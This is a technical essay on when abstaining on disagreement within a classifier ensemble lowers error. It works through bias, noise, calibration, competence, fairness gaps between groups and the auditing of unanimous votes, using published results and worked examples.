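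Abstaining on a biased example lowers the error rate of any model that is right more often than not, even though disagreement reduces members' error on that example. Variance can't bring a member's error on a biased example below one half. The minority share, d, is at most 0.5, so without noise the error, 1 − d, is at least 50%. Noise pulls the error towards one half but never past it. Members therefore have a higher error on a biased example than on most unbiased ones.

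The harmful examples are biased ones where the members agree. Member error on them is close to 100%, but a rule that abstains on disagreement retains them.

With more than two labels, dissent on a biased example reduces error less, because a dissenting member may choose another wrong label. Domingos proved that variance then reduces error only in proportion to the share of dissenters that choose the best label. Suppose there are ten labels, and 40% of members dissent from a wrong vote, split evenly among the other nine labels. Only about 4.4% of members choose the best label, so the members' average error is nearly 96%, compared with 60% if there were two labels.

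### How much bias the retained set can hold

Equal bias is a convenient assumption, but the retained set could well have more of it than the abstained set. To see how much more it would take to reverse the conclusion, drop the assumption and leave out noise. The two error rates are then

u = bU + (1 − 2bU)dU and v = bV + (1 − 2bV)dV,

where bU and bV are the shares of biased examples in the abstained and retained sets. Bias in the abstained set only raises u, so the worst case for abstaining is bU = 0, with all the bias in the retained set.

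With dU = 0.40 and dV = 0.05, the abstained error is then 40% and the retained error is 0.05 + 0.90·bV. The two are equal when bV = 0.35/0.90, or about 0.389. Abstaining therefore lowers the member error unless the vote is wrong on at least about 39% of the retained examples.

In general, the breaking point when no abstained example is biased is

bV = (dU − dV) / (1 − 2dV).

It depends mostly on how divided the abstained votes are. The table keeps dV at 0.05.

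| Average minority share on the abstained set | Breaking point if no abstained example is biased | Breaking point if 20% of them are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 28% | 37% |
| 0.40 | 39% | 43% |

An ensemble that abstains mainly on 80–20 votes can therefore fail with a fairly ordinary amount of bias, but one that abstains mainly on 60–40 votes fails only if the vote is wrong unusually often.

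These figures assume that biased and unbiased examples in the retained set have the same average minority share. In the worst case, the members are unanimous whenever the vote is wrong. Each wrong vote then counts as a full mistake, v rises to dV + bV, and the breaking point falls from 39% to 35%. This gives a second guarantee, with no assumption about bias, that abstaining lowers the member error if the vote's error on the retained set is below dU − dV. The guarantee holds for any number of labels. It also holds with noise if "wrong" means different from the observed label, because a case with a known outcome has a member error of d when the vote is right and at most 1 when it is wrong.

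In practice, the error rate on retained votes varies widely between datasets. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and abstained when a statistical test couldn't rule out a tie between the two leading labels. They counted abstentions as errors, but dividing their accuracy by the share of cases retained gives the accuracy on those cases. For ensembles of 20 networks, the vote was wrong on about 2% of retained cases in a dataset on seizures, 15% in a census dataset, 21% in one on German credit and 31% in one on doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

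All of these are below 39%, but the warfarin figure is close, and it would be past the breaking point for an ensemble with a dU of 0.30 and no bias in the abstained set. Abstaining could remove few of the warfarin mistakes because the networks agreed so often that the rule abstained on only about 3% of cases. Black and colleagues prove that a label their ensemble returns is unlikely to differ from the vote of a very large ensemble, but they note that this vote can itself be wrong, so their guarantee limits variance but not bias.

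An ensemble past its breaking point would have a high overall error. If u is at least 40% and v is higher, then t lies between them and is also above 40%. A model that is wrong on 17% of cases therefore can't be past that point, however its bias is distributed. We need the equal-bias argument only for models whose overall error is at or above dU, which usually means that the task is hard or that the ensemble abstains even on votes that aren't very close.

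## When abstaining lowers the error of the vote

A bank that returns the ensemble's vote removes most of the variance before it abstains on anything. The guarantees for a single model depend on that variance, so they don't show that abstaining would help this bank.

### Equal bias and noise leave the vote nothing to gain

Take two labels and a very large ensemble. The vote misses the best possible label only on biased examples, so the minority share d drops out of the formula for member error. If bias and noise are uncorrelated within a set, and b is again the share of biased examples, that leaves

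vote error = n + (1 − 2n)b.

If bias b and noise n are the same in the abstained and retained sets, the vote has the same error rate in both, and abstaining where members disagree is no better than abstaining at random. The assumption behind Cooper and colleagues' argument for abstaining with a single model therefore implies that abstaining does not lower the vote's error rate. In the earlier example, with 10% bias and no noise, a member's error rate is 42% on the abstained set and 14% on the retained set, but the vote's error rate is 10% on both.

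Even extreme disagreement among the members doesn't mean the vote is likely to be wrong. Bank A's vote was right on every split loan, so abstaining on them raised its error rate from 8% to 10%. The same would happen if those loans had each split 51 to 49 with the majority always right, although the average member would then be wrong on 49% of them.

A real ensemble is finite, which gives disagreement a small role. Let f be the probability that the ensemble's vote differs from that of a very large ensemble. With 101 members, f is about 42% where the very large ensemble would split 51–49, 16% at 55–45 and 2% at 60–40. The vote error becomes

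n + (1 − 2n)(b + (1 − 2b)f),

which is the formula for member error with f in place of d. If the true minority shares in the abstained set are spread evenly between 15% and 50%, f averages about 6% there and is practically zero in the retained set. With 10% bias and no noise, the vote is then wrong on about 14.5% of abstained examples and 10% of retained ones. With 1,001 members the gap shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1.4. A bank could get the same benefit by training more members, without abstaining on anyone.

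### The vote's error at each majority share

Let r(m) be the probability that the vote is wrong on an example with majority share m, measured against the observed label. The vote's error on the abstained set is the average of r(m) over examples with m below κ, and its error on the retained set is the average over the rest. By the accounting identity, abstaining lowers the vote error exactly when

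average of r(m) where m < κ > average of r(m) where m ≥ κ.

Checking this takes labels, because the vote counts alone put no limit on the vote's error.

If r(m) falls as m rises, every abstained example has a higher chance of a wrong vote than any retained example, so the condition holds at every threshold that leaves examples on both sides. A result from Abdaljalil and colleagues implies that raising the threshold also can't increase the error rate on retained examples.

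A steady fall is sufficient but not necessary, as these invented results for 1,000 examples show:

| Majority share | Examples | Wrong votes | r(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.95 to 1 | 700 | 35 | 5% |

The vote is wrong on 12.5% of all the examples. Abstaining lowers this to a retained error of 9.4% with κ at 0.60, 8.1% at 0.80 and 5% at 0.95, even though r(m) rises partway. Abstaining on another band lowers the retained error exactly when that band's error rate is higher than that of the examples still retained. The second band meets this condition because its error rate is 20%, compared with 8.1% for the two bands above it. If the top band had 210 wrong votes instead of 35, the vote would be wrong on 30% of all the examples. Abstaining on the first band alone would then lower the error to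 28.9%, but abstaining on the first two would bring it back to 30%.

For a very large ensemble with two labels, r(m) is again n + (1 − 2n)b, where n and b are now the noise and bias among examples with majority share m. So r(m) can fall as m rises only if noise or bias is more common where votes are close. Abstaining therefore helps the vote only if the assumption of equal bias and noise is false.

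The vote is likely to be wrong more often on cases where members disagree. If people with similar records often have different outcomes, noise is high, and each resample of the training data may change the model's prediction. Members then split on cases where even the best label is often wrong. If noise were 40% on the abstained set and 5% on the retained set, with no bias, those would also be the vote's error rates. Bias may also be more common where members disagree, since a small systematic error is enough to make a nearly even vote wrong. But neither tendency always holds. Linear models that all misjudge self-employed applicants in the same way would produce wrong votes with large majorities.

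With two labels, the vote error can also be worked out from the member error. A member errs with probability d when the vote is right and 1 − d when it is wrong, so

member error = d + (1 − 2d)r(m), and r(m) = (member error − d) / (1 − 2d).

On Old Adult, Cooper and colleagues report an error near 40% on the abstained set and 8% on the retained set. If the 40% describes the vote, abstaining clearly helped. If it describes single random forests, whether abstaining helped the vote depends on how evenly the forests split. Treating d and r as uncorrelated on the abstained set, an average minority share of 32% would imply a vote error of about 22% there. An average of 38% would imply a vote error of only 8%, and abstaining would have barely lowered the vote's error.

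### Calibration and disagreement

An ensemble is calibrated if each label's share of the vote matches how often that label is correct. With two labels, this means r(m) = 1 − m, so 70–30 votes are wrong 30% of the time and 90–10 votes are wrong 10% of the time. Since 1 − m falls as m rises, abstaining lowers the vote error of a calibrated ensemble at every threshold.

Calibration is a much stronger condition than abstaining needs. An ensemble whose 70–30 votes are wrong 45% of the time and whose 90–10 votes are wrong 25% of the time is badly overconfident, but its closer votes are still wrong more often, so abstaining on them still lowers the error rate. If the ensemble is calibrated, the average minority share on the retained set equals the vote error there, and Chow's rule with a penalty of c per abstention becomes a threshold of κ = 1 − c.

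Substituting r(m) = d into the formula for member error gives d + (1 − 2d)d = 2d(1 − d), which is the probability that two members disagree. On average, members of a calibrated ensemble therefore disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the observed labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proved this for any number of labels.

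The derivation for two labels groups the examples by vote share. Consider the group in which a fraction q of members choose label 0. Two members drawn at random disagree if one chooses 0 and the other 1, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a fraction q of these examples have label 0, and on those a random member errs with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q have label 1, and on those a random member errs with probability q. The expected error rate in the group is therefore also 2q(1 − q). Since the disagreement rate and the expected error rate are equal in every group, they are equal overall.

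The probability that two members disagree need not match a member's error rate on any single example. When the vote splits 70–30, two members disagree with probability 42%, while a member's error rate is 30% if the vote is right and 70% if it is wrong. The two match only on average over many such votes. If the vote is right on 70% of them, a member's average error rate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42%.

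The equality is surprising because two models with the same error rate could disagree at any rate from zero to twice their error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) had found it in models trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds even for networks trained on the same data. The table gives their averages over 100 image classifiers, each trained on 10,000 examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

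| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Networks that shared their training data agreed slightly too often for their error rate. Their calibration error was also about twice as large.

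This is useful for estimating a model's error without labels, but it does little to show whether abstaining helps. Suppose an ensemble is unanimous on 800 of 1,000 loans and wrong on 24 of them. It splits 80–20 on the other 200, and the vote is right on all 200. A single member makes 24 + 0.2 × 200 = 64 mistakes on average, and two members disagree on 0.32 × 200 = 64 loans on average. The disagreement rate and a single member's average error rate are both 6.4%, yet abstaining on the split votes raises the vote's error rate from 2.4% to 3%. The totals match because the vote is right more often than calibration would predict on the split loans and less often on the unanimous ones.

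*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives a shorter proof. Disagreement is the error rate that members would have if the true labels were drawn at random according to the ensemble's vote shares. If the ensemble is calibrated, the real labels occur at those frequencies, so disagreement equals the members' actual error rate. The proof also works for the probabilities that a single network produces.

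They also object that the method is circular. Estimating error from disagreement requires knowing that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Checking that takes labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but think calibration may be safe to assume when the new data resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as disagreement increased, both on ordinary test images and on images from a different source, so it was least reliable on the examples an abstaining ensemble has to judge. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, but this doesn't establish the ordering that abstaining needs, because they measured the error of a prediction drawn at random from the ensemble. That error would rise with disagreement even if r(m) were flat. For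 example, with r(m) fixed at 10%, member error is 0.1 + 0.8d.

Agreement can also be informative where calibration is poor. On a dataset of shifted images with poor calibration, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.979 between actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted from agreement. This result is for overall accuracy, so it doesn't identify which examples to abstain on.

### A competent ensemble may gain nothing by abstaining

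Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, looked for a condition under which voting can't be worse than using a single member. Let W be the fraction of members that are wrong on an example. They call an ensemble competent if, for every s from 0 to 1/2,

P(s ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − s).

The vote error of a competent ensemble is at most the average error of its members. Without competence, the vote error can reach twice that average.

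With two labels, a threshold rule that abstains when the majority share is at most 1 − s abstains on the examples with W between s and 1 − s. Competence therefore means that, at every threshold, the majority vote is right on at least half of the abstained examples, if ties count as wrong. This caps the abstained error u at 50%, but it doesn't show that u is higher than the retained error v, which it must be for abstaining to lower the error rate.

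Two invented ensembles of 100 members show how different the two questions are. The first is adapted from an example by Theisen and colleagues. In each ensemble, some members are wrong on the same 100 of 1,000 loans, and every other prediction is right.

| | 51 members wrong | 49 members wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | No | Yes |
| Average member error | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Vote error on all loans | 10% | 0% |
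| Vote error after abstaining on split votes | 0% | 0% |

Abstaining removes every mistake of the incompetent ensemble and does nothing for the competent one except withhold 100 correct labels.

Competence limits how much abstaining can lower the error. If t is now the vote error on all cases, the error falls by (U/V)(u − t), which is at most (U/V)(0.5 − t). A competent ensemble with a vote error of 10% that abstains on 5% of cases can lower its error by at most 0.05/0.95 × 0.40, or about 2.1 percentage points. If an abstention is more than half as bad as a mistake, abstaining on every case below a threshold always does a competent ensemble more harm than good.

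Most ordinary ensembles are probably competent. Theisen and colleagues checked random forests, bagged classifiers and several kinds of neural network on held-out data. They found small violations of the competence condition on only two tasks, both for ensembles of 25 fine-tuned BERT language models, and these may be chance results from small test sets. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) describes other simple cases in which the condition fails.

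The same experiments give some evidence on calibration. On all seven text tasks, the BERT models disagreed with each other less often than they were wrong. With two labels, member error minus disagreement is the average of (1 − 2d)(r(m) − d). A positive difference means that the vote's error rate exceeds its minority share on average, with unanimous votes weighted most. Those ensembles were probably overconfident and made many mistakes that no threshold on agreement could catch.

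### Do bias and disagreement occur together?

Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) provide the best direct evidence that bias is unequally distributed, in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*. They trained many copies of each network, often 50 or 100, and measured squared-error bias and variance for each test image. Each network gives a probability for every label. Squared bias is the squared distance between the networks' average probabilities and the observed label, written as 1 for that label and 0 for the others. Variance is the average squared distance of each network's probabilities from that average.

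On correctly classified images, squared bias and variance rose together, and a straight line fitted to their logarithms had an R² of 0.977 to 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit) across four combinations of network and dataset. On misclassified images, squared bias was larger than variance. The pattern became stronger as networks grew, and the smallest network tested didn't show it, so it may not hold for simple models such as logistic regression.

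These results contradict the idea that bias is spread evenly over examples, but they are weaker evidence about the vote than an R² of 0.99 suggests. Under right-or-wrong loss, the averaged prediction has no error on correctly classified images, so a strong relation among those images can't show that wrong votes are more common where members disagree.

Part of the relation is also arithmetic. If members give only labels, there are two labels, and the vote is right, then squared bias is 2d² and variance is 2d(1 − d), so both must rise with d in any ensemble. The relation doesn't have to hold when members give probabilities. Every network could give the right label a probability of 0.6, which would produce bias with no variance. The results suggest that large networks seldom do this, and that copies usually disagree on examples where the right label is uncertain. This is encouraging for abstaining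 on disagreement, because the votes would not reveal uncertainty that every copy shared.

A simple model from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows how r(m) might behave when members tend to make the same mistakes. A member errs when the sum of two terms passes a cut-off. One term is the example's difficulty, which is the same for all members, and the other is random and independent for each member. Both are normally distributed, and ρ is the fraction of the total variance due to difficulty. If e is the member error and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the vote error can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ) however many members vote. With a member error of 20%, this floor is 11.7% for ρ = 0.5 and 17.3% for ρ = 0.8.

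From the same assumptions one can derive

r(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(k·Φ⁻¹(m))), where k = −2√(1 − ρ)·Φ⁻¹(e)/ρ.

For a member error of 20% this gives:

| Majority share | r(m), ρ = 0.5 | r(m), ρ = 0.8 | r(m) if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 35% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 10% | 1% |

As long as members are right more often than not, k is positive and r(m) falls, whatever the correlation. With κ at 0.854, abstaining lowers the vote error from 11.7% to 2.2% at 57% coverage when ρ = 0.5, but only from 17.3% to 9.7% at 73% coverage when ρ = 0.8. Shared mistakes make abstaining less effective in this model but never harmful. The model leaves out the possibility of a separate group of examples that nearly every member gets wrong, which could make r(m) rise near unanimity.

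Recent experiments mostly find that closer votes are wrong more often, but how much more varies widely. *VERDICT* (2026) tested programs that read drawings of chemical structures in documents. Across four datasets, accepting a reading only if at least three programs agreed divided the error rate by 1.8 to 11.8 and kept 52.5% to 95% of the images. Combining the programs without abstaining changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points, so most of the improvement came from abstaining. The task probably suits abstaining on disagreement, because there are so many possible structures that two programs seldom produce the same wrong one.

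Disagreement is a weaker sign of error when the models share a bias. *Wrong Together* (2026) used several language models to simulate people's answers to questions, and tested whether disagreement between the models could identify bad estimates. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate has more disagreement than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.87 for differences between estimates and about 0.71 for the estimates themselves, probably because subtracting one estimate from another cancels any error common to all the models and leaves the errors on which they differ. These were numerical estimates rather than votes, but voting involves no subtraction that would remove shared errors.

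How the members are made to differ also matters. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble for outlining structures in images. Networks with the same training data but different random starts detected failures better than networks trained on different subsets of the data. Networks in the second kind of ensemble disagree partly because they saw different examples.

### Why recalibrating the votes barely helps

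The table of four bands shows how much a poor ordering raises the error. At 80% coverage, a threshold on majority share retains the top two bands, with an error of 8.1%. Abstaining instead on the bands with 40% and 30% error would leave 55 mistakes among 800 examples, or 6.9%. Rabanser and Papernot call this difference ranking error, the accuracy lost compared with retaining the same number of examples most likely to be right.

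Ranking error is one of five terms in their bound on the selective-classification gap, which is the difference between the accuracy on retained examples and the highest accuracy possible with perfect ordering. The other terms are noise among the retained examples, the limits of the chosen class of models, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and shifted data. The terms can affect one another, since a more capable model often ranks examples better too, but separating them is still useful because each has a different remedy.

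Recalibration replaces a confidence score with one that better matches the observed error rates. If the new score preserves the order of the examples, the same examples are retained at any given coverage, so the retained error can't change. In the four-band example, rescaling the majority shares would leave the 1.25 points of ranking error unchanged. Removing that error would require a score that places the third band below the second. With 100 examples in each band, the difference between 20 and 30 wrong votes could easily be chance, so reordering the bands on this evidence would be risky.

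Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With more than two labels, this can slightly change how examples rank by confidence, but it never changes which label a network scores highest. Applying it to the members of a voting ensemble therefore leaves every vote and every majority share unchanged.

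Rabanser and Papernot compared methods on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using three sizes of network. Temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the selective-classification gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. These ensembles averaged the networks' probabilities instead of counting votes, so the result supports combining several models but doesn't show that the majority's share of the vote is the best way to rank examples.

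Disagreement may not be the best signal for abstaining. *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) compared the final version of a model with nine other saved versions on 7,749 queries where several similar objects could be meant. The final version was wrong on 62.3% of queries overall. All ten versions agreed on 18.4% of queries, and the final version was wrong on 35.3% of those. By the accounting identity, it was wrong on about 68% of the rest. Low agreement did identify the worse answers, but the ensemble was badly calibrated, since a calibrated ensemble is never wrong when it is unanimous. When the same number of queries was kept by choosing those where the model gave its own answer the highest probability, the error was 29.4%, about six points lower than with unanimity.

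## Measure how much of the error abstaining can remove

If every member gives the same wrong label, the majority share is 1, so the ensemble does not abstain at any threshold. These errors limit how much of the total error abstaining on disagreement can remove.

Suppose an ensemble votes on 1,000 examples. All the members agree on 900 of them, and 5% of those votes are wrong. The other 100 votes are split, and 45% of those are wrong. The ensemble makes 45 mistakes on unanimous votes and 45 on split ones, for an error rate of 9%. Abstaining on every split vote leaves 45 mistakes among 900 examples, or 5%. No threshold lowers the rate further, because even the highest, κ = 1, retains every unanimous vote.

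The 45 errors on which all members agree remain at any threshold, so abstaining can remove at most half of this ensemble's mistakes. The error rate on the retained cases could fall below the rate on unanimous cases only if nearly unanimous votes were wrong less often than unanimous ones.

Some votes are unanimous only because the ensemble is small. If 5% of a very large ensemble would dissent on an example, ten members would all agree about 60% of the time, but 101 members would do so only 0.6% of the time. Adding members can therefore reveal this disagreement, but it can't reveal a mistake that nearly every model from the same training process would make.

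Those mistakes come from noise and bias, so reducing them takes better data or a better model. Rabanser and Papernot compared a small network with two larger ones on two image datasets, and the larger networks came closer to ideal abstention. They also found that accuracy at a given coverage was lower on images whose human labellers disagreed more. They recommend collecting repeated labels to address the noise and using a more capable model to address the bias.

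### What Cooper and colleagues tested

Cooper and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of this rule on ordinary classifiers. They set aside 20% to 30% of each dataset for testing, drew 101 resamples of the rest, and trained one model on each resample. The ensemble abstained when self-consistency was below 0.75 (fewer than 87 of the 101 models agreed on a label). They repeated this with ten random train-test splits for each of the four smaller datasets and five for each of the others.

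| Dataset | Examples | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| South German Credit | 690 | Good or bad credit |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | Reoffending within two years |
| Taiwan Credit | 30,000 | Default on a credit card |
| Old Adult | 30,162 | Income of at least $50,000 |
| New Adult, Public Coverage | 138,554 | Public health insurance |
| New Adult, Income | 195,665 | Income of at least $50,000 |
| New Adult, Employment | 378,817 | Having a job |
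| HMDA, New York 2017 | 244,107 | Approval of a mortgage application |
| HMDA, Texas 2017 | 576,978 | Approval of a mortgage application |

The New Adult datasets are Californian census records, and HMDA stands for the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, under which US lenders report loan applications. The main results cover logistic regression, decision trees and random forests.

The random-forest results on Old Adult don't quite add up. By the accounting identity, the errors of about 40% on the abstained set and 8% on the retained set, weighted by size, should average to the 17% reported for all cases. The ensemble abstained on 11.2% of women and 28.4% of men. Single forests had an error of 9.0% for women and 21.2% for men, which average to 17% if about a third of the test cases are women. The ensemble then abstained on about 22.5% of all cases, and the weighted sum is

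0.225 × 40% + 0.775 × 8% ≈ 15%.

The two points are probably missing because the 17% describes single forests and the 8% describes the vote, though this is an inference. If the 40% also describes the vote, abstaining lowered the vote's error from about 15% to 8% and removed about nine of every 15 mistakes. The other six were on votes with a majority share of at least 0.854.

### Bagging before measuring disagreement

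An ensemble that withholds a fifth of its predictions may be impractical, so Cooper and colleagues also tested a two-stage version, which they call super ensembling. Each of its 101 members is itself a bagged ensemble of 15 to 51 models, depending on the dataset. Each member casts one vote, and the same cut-off of 0.75 applies to the 101 votes.

On Old Adult, bagging the forests before abstaining cut abstentions from 28.4% to 5.4% for men and from 11.2% to 2.0% for women, while the retained error rose from 8% to 14%. On COMPAS, bagging cut abstentions from 54% of people to about 11%, while the retained error rose from about 23% to between 30% and 32%.

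Suppose 60% of single models would choose the wrong label for some case. A bag of 51 such models returns the wrong label about 93% of the time, if its models behave like independent draws. The 101 bags then split roughly 93 to 7, well above the threshold, so the ensemble returns the wrong label, even though single models would split only about 60 to 40. Bagging widens the margin in the same way when 60% of single models are right, so the two-stage version also returns more correct labels. Agreement between bags is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between single models, and a threshold chosen for one shouldn't be used for the other.

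The two-stage results also help to show what the 40% on Old Adult describes. The bags answered about 96% of cases and were wrong on about 13.5% of those. If they would have been wrong on 40% to 50% of the rest, their vote had an overall error of about 15%. The vote of the single forests should have a similar overall error, which is possible only if it would have been wrong on nearly 40% of the cases where it abstained. So abstaining probably helped the vote here, as well as the single forests.

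### Stable models leave little to remove

The same rule can remove most of one learning method's mistakes but almost none of another's. The table shows the results for women in New Adult Income.

| Members | Women abstained on | Single-model error | Retained error | Mistakes left per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions | 1.0% | 21.5% | 21.1% | 20.9 |
| Decision trees | 49.2% | 24.4% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
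| Bagged decision trees | 13.3% | 24.4% | 14.5% | 12.6 |

Logistic regression is stable on a dataset this large, so the 101 regressions agreed about nearly every woman, including the roughly 21% they got wrong. Decision trees are unstable, so they disagree more often on the cases they get wrong.

This doesn't show that the trees find patterns that the regressions miss. The trees made predictions for only half of the women, probably the easier half, and the regressions may be just as accurate on that half. A fair comparison would hold coverage equal, for example by letting a logistic regression abstain on the half of women for whom its predicted probability is closest to 50%.

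The single trees' low retained error also came with more abstentions. For every 100 women, the single trees abstained on about 36 more than the bagged trees did and made nine fewer mistakes. Each extra abstention therefore removed about a quarter of a mistake, so the extra abstentions are worthwhile only if an abstention is less than about a quarter as bad as a mistake.

Texas mortgages show the same contrast. On applications from women, the regressions abstained on 1.0% and their error fell from 15.7% to 15.3%, while the trees abstained on 36.2% and their error fell from 17.2% to 2.6%. But unstable models can still have a high error on the cases they don't abstain on. On COMPAS, the forests abstained on more than half of the people and were still wrong on almost a quarter of the rest, though much of that remaining error could be noise.

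The remaining mistakes can also be concentrated in one class. Among women in Taiwan Credit, abstaining lowered the decision trees' error from 26.8% to 9.6%. The published rates of predictions and mistakes imply that single trees missed about 59% of the women who defaulted, while the vote missed about 79% of the defaulters in the retained set. Most of the women repaid, and the trees rarely agreed on a prediction of default, so the retained set contained many easy repayers and a few defaulters whom nearly every tree misclassified. The lower error rate would mislead a lender that cares mainly about defaults.

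### Abstaining can widen gaps between groups

Errors that the ensemble's members agree on may also be concentrated in one group of people. In New Adult Employment, the decision trees abstained on almost the same share of women and men, 22.5% and 22.3%. The error rate fell from 24.8% to 17.8% for women and from 20.0% to 12.0% for men, so the gap between them grew from 4.8 to 5.8 percentage points. In Old Adult, random forests abstained far more often on men, and the gap shrank from 12.2 to 6.5 points. Cooper and colleagues say that such unequal abstention is uncommon, and that it may be better than making more mistakes about one group.

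Abstaining can also raise a group's error rate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested single neural networks that abstained when their confidence was low, using five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right label. In one set of chest X-rays, most patients with fluid around the lungs already had a chest tube, so a network could learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

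Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but its effect on the worst group varied:

- On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the network abstained more.
- On the chest X-rays, on online comments and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, it rose at some coverages and fell at others.
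- On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage, while the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Results were similar when the confidence came from Monte Carlo dropout, which resembles an ensemble because it runs one network many times with different random parts switched off each time.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define the margin of a prediction as its confidence if it is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A network that abstains below a confidence of τ removes the predictions with margins between −τ and τ. If F(x) is the fraction of margins at or below x, the accuracy on the rest is

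(1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

They prove a rule for symmetric margin distributions in which log F is concave up to the mean, as it is for a normal distribution. Raising τ never lowers accuracy if the network was right at least half the time before abstaining, and never increases it otherwise.

The rule applies to each group separately, so abstaining can lower the overall error rate while raising it for one group. Suppose margins are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1 for 90% of people and −0.25 for the other 10%.

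| | Error before abstaining | Error with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20.3% | 8.6% |
| Minority group | 59.9% | 68.2% |

Overall error falls by more than half, but the remaining predictions for the minority group are wrong more often. In a large ensemble, the share of members that vote with the majority can serve as the confidence score. The condition is then that the vote is right on at least half of the group.

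Even when networks are right more than half the time, abstaining more often can lower their accuracy on the cases they still answer if the distribution of margins is lopsided. In the worst groups on Waterbirds and the chest X-rays, the networks were mostly right, but the margins had a long tail of confident mistakes. Accuracy there first rose and then fell as coverage decreased.

Even when abstaining lowers a group's error, the group may get less than its share of the improvement. Jones and colleagues compare each network with a reference that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks which ones at random, without regard to group. In the example above, the reference would have an error of 35.5% on the minority instead of 68.2%. They prove that if the two groups' margins have the same log-concave distribution apart from a shift, the worse group never does better than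 it would under the reference.

Beating the reference is hard when the groups' initial error rates are far apart. If the network is wrong on 40% of one group and 5% of everyone else, the density of margins at zero must be at least eight times as high in the worse group as in the rest. The network would then abstain mostly on that group's doubtful cases.

Their remedy is to narrow the gap before abstaining, by training networks to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. When they did this, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. This method requires knowing each training example's group, which many organisations don't record.

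Recent results fit the 50% rule. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. On Waterbirds, the descriptions were either the names of 200 bird species, grouped into two classes, or just the words "waterbird" and "landbird". The models abstained when their scores for the two classes were close.

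| Model and descriptions | Worst-group error, 90% coverage | Worst-group error, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP, two words | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP, two words | 73.0% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP, two words | 51.2% | 52.7% |

Overall error fell in all six cases. Worst-group error fell in the three cases where it started below 50% and rose in the three where it started above 50%. For OpenAI CLIP with two words, overall error fell from 27.9% to 24.6% while worst-group error rose, so someone checking only overall error would have thought abstaining was working.

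Sahoo and colleagues also show that the gap between the two class scores was larger when a bird matched its background, so the models abstained more on birds photographed in unusual places. Using only the higher of the two scores evened out abstention on Waterbirds, but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points with species names and 80% coverage. On a second dataset, the same change raised the worst group's error by 5.4 to 6.6 points. They suggest comparing any such fix with adding random noise to the original score, which also evens out abstention.

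*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining can amplify existing disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, and that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups. But on Old Adult the forests abstained more on men, the larger group, so which groups see more abstention has to be measured for each application.

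### Audit the unanimous votes

Finding agreed errors requires labels, but reviewers usually see only the cases on which an ensemble abstained, and those contain no agreed errors. An audit should draw a random sample of unanimous votes from the cases the ensemble handles in practice, leaving out any example that a member saw in training. If a large ensemble is rarely unanimous, the audit can sample the votes with the highest majority shares. The people who label the sample shouldn't see the votes, because knowing that 101 models agree may sway them.

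Suppose the auditors label n unanimous examples and find that k of the votes are wrong. The estimated error is k/n, and the Wilson interval, which Sahoo and colleagues use for their groups, shows how far off that estimate could plausibly be:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4),

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Labelled | Wrong | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
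| 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 13.3% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
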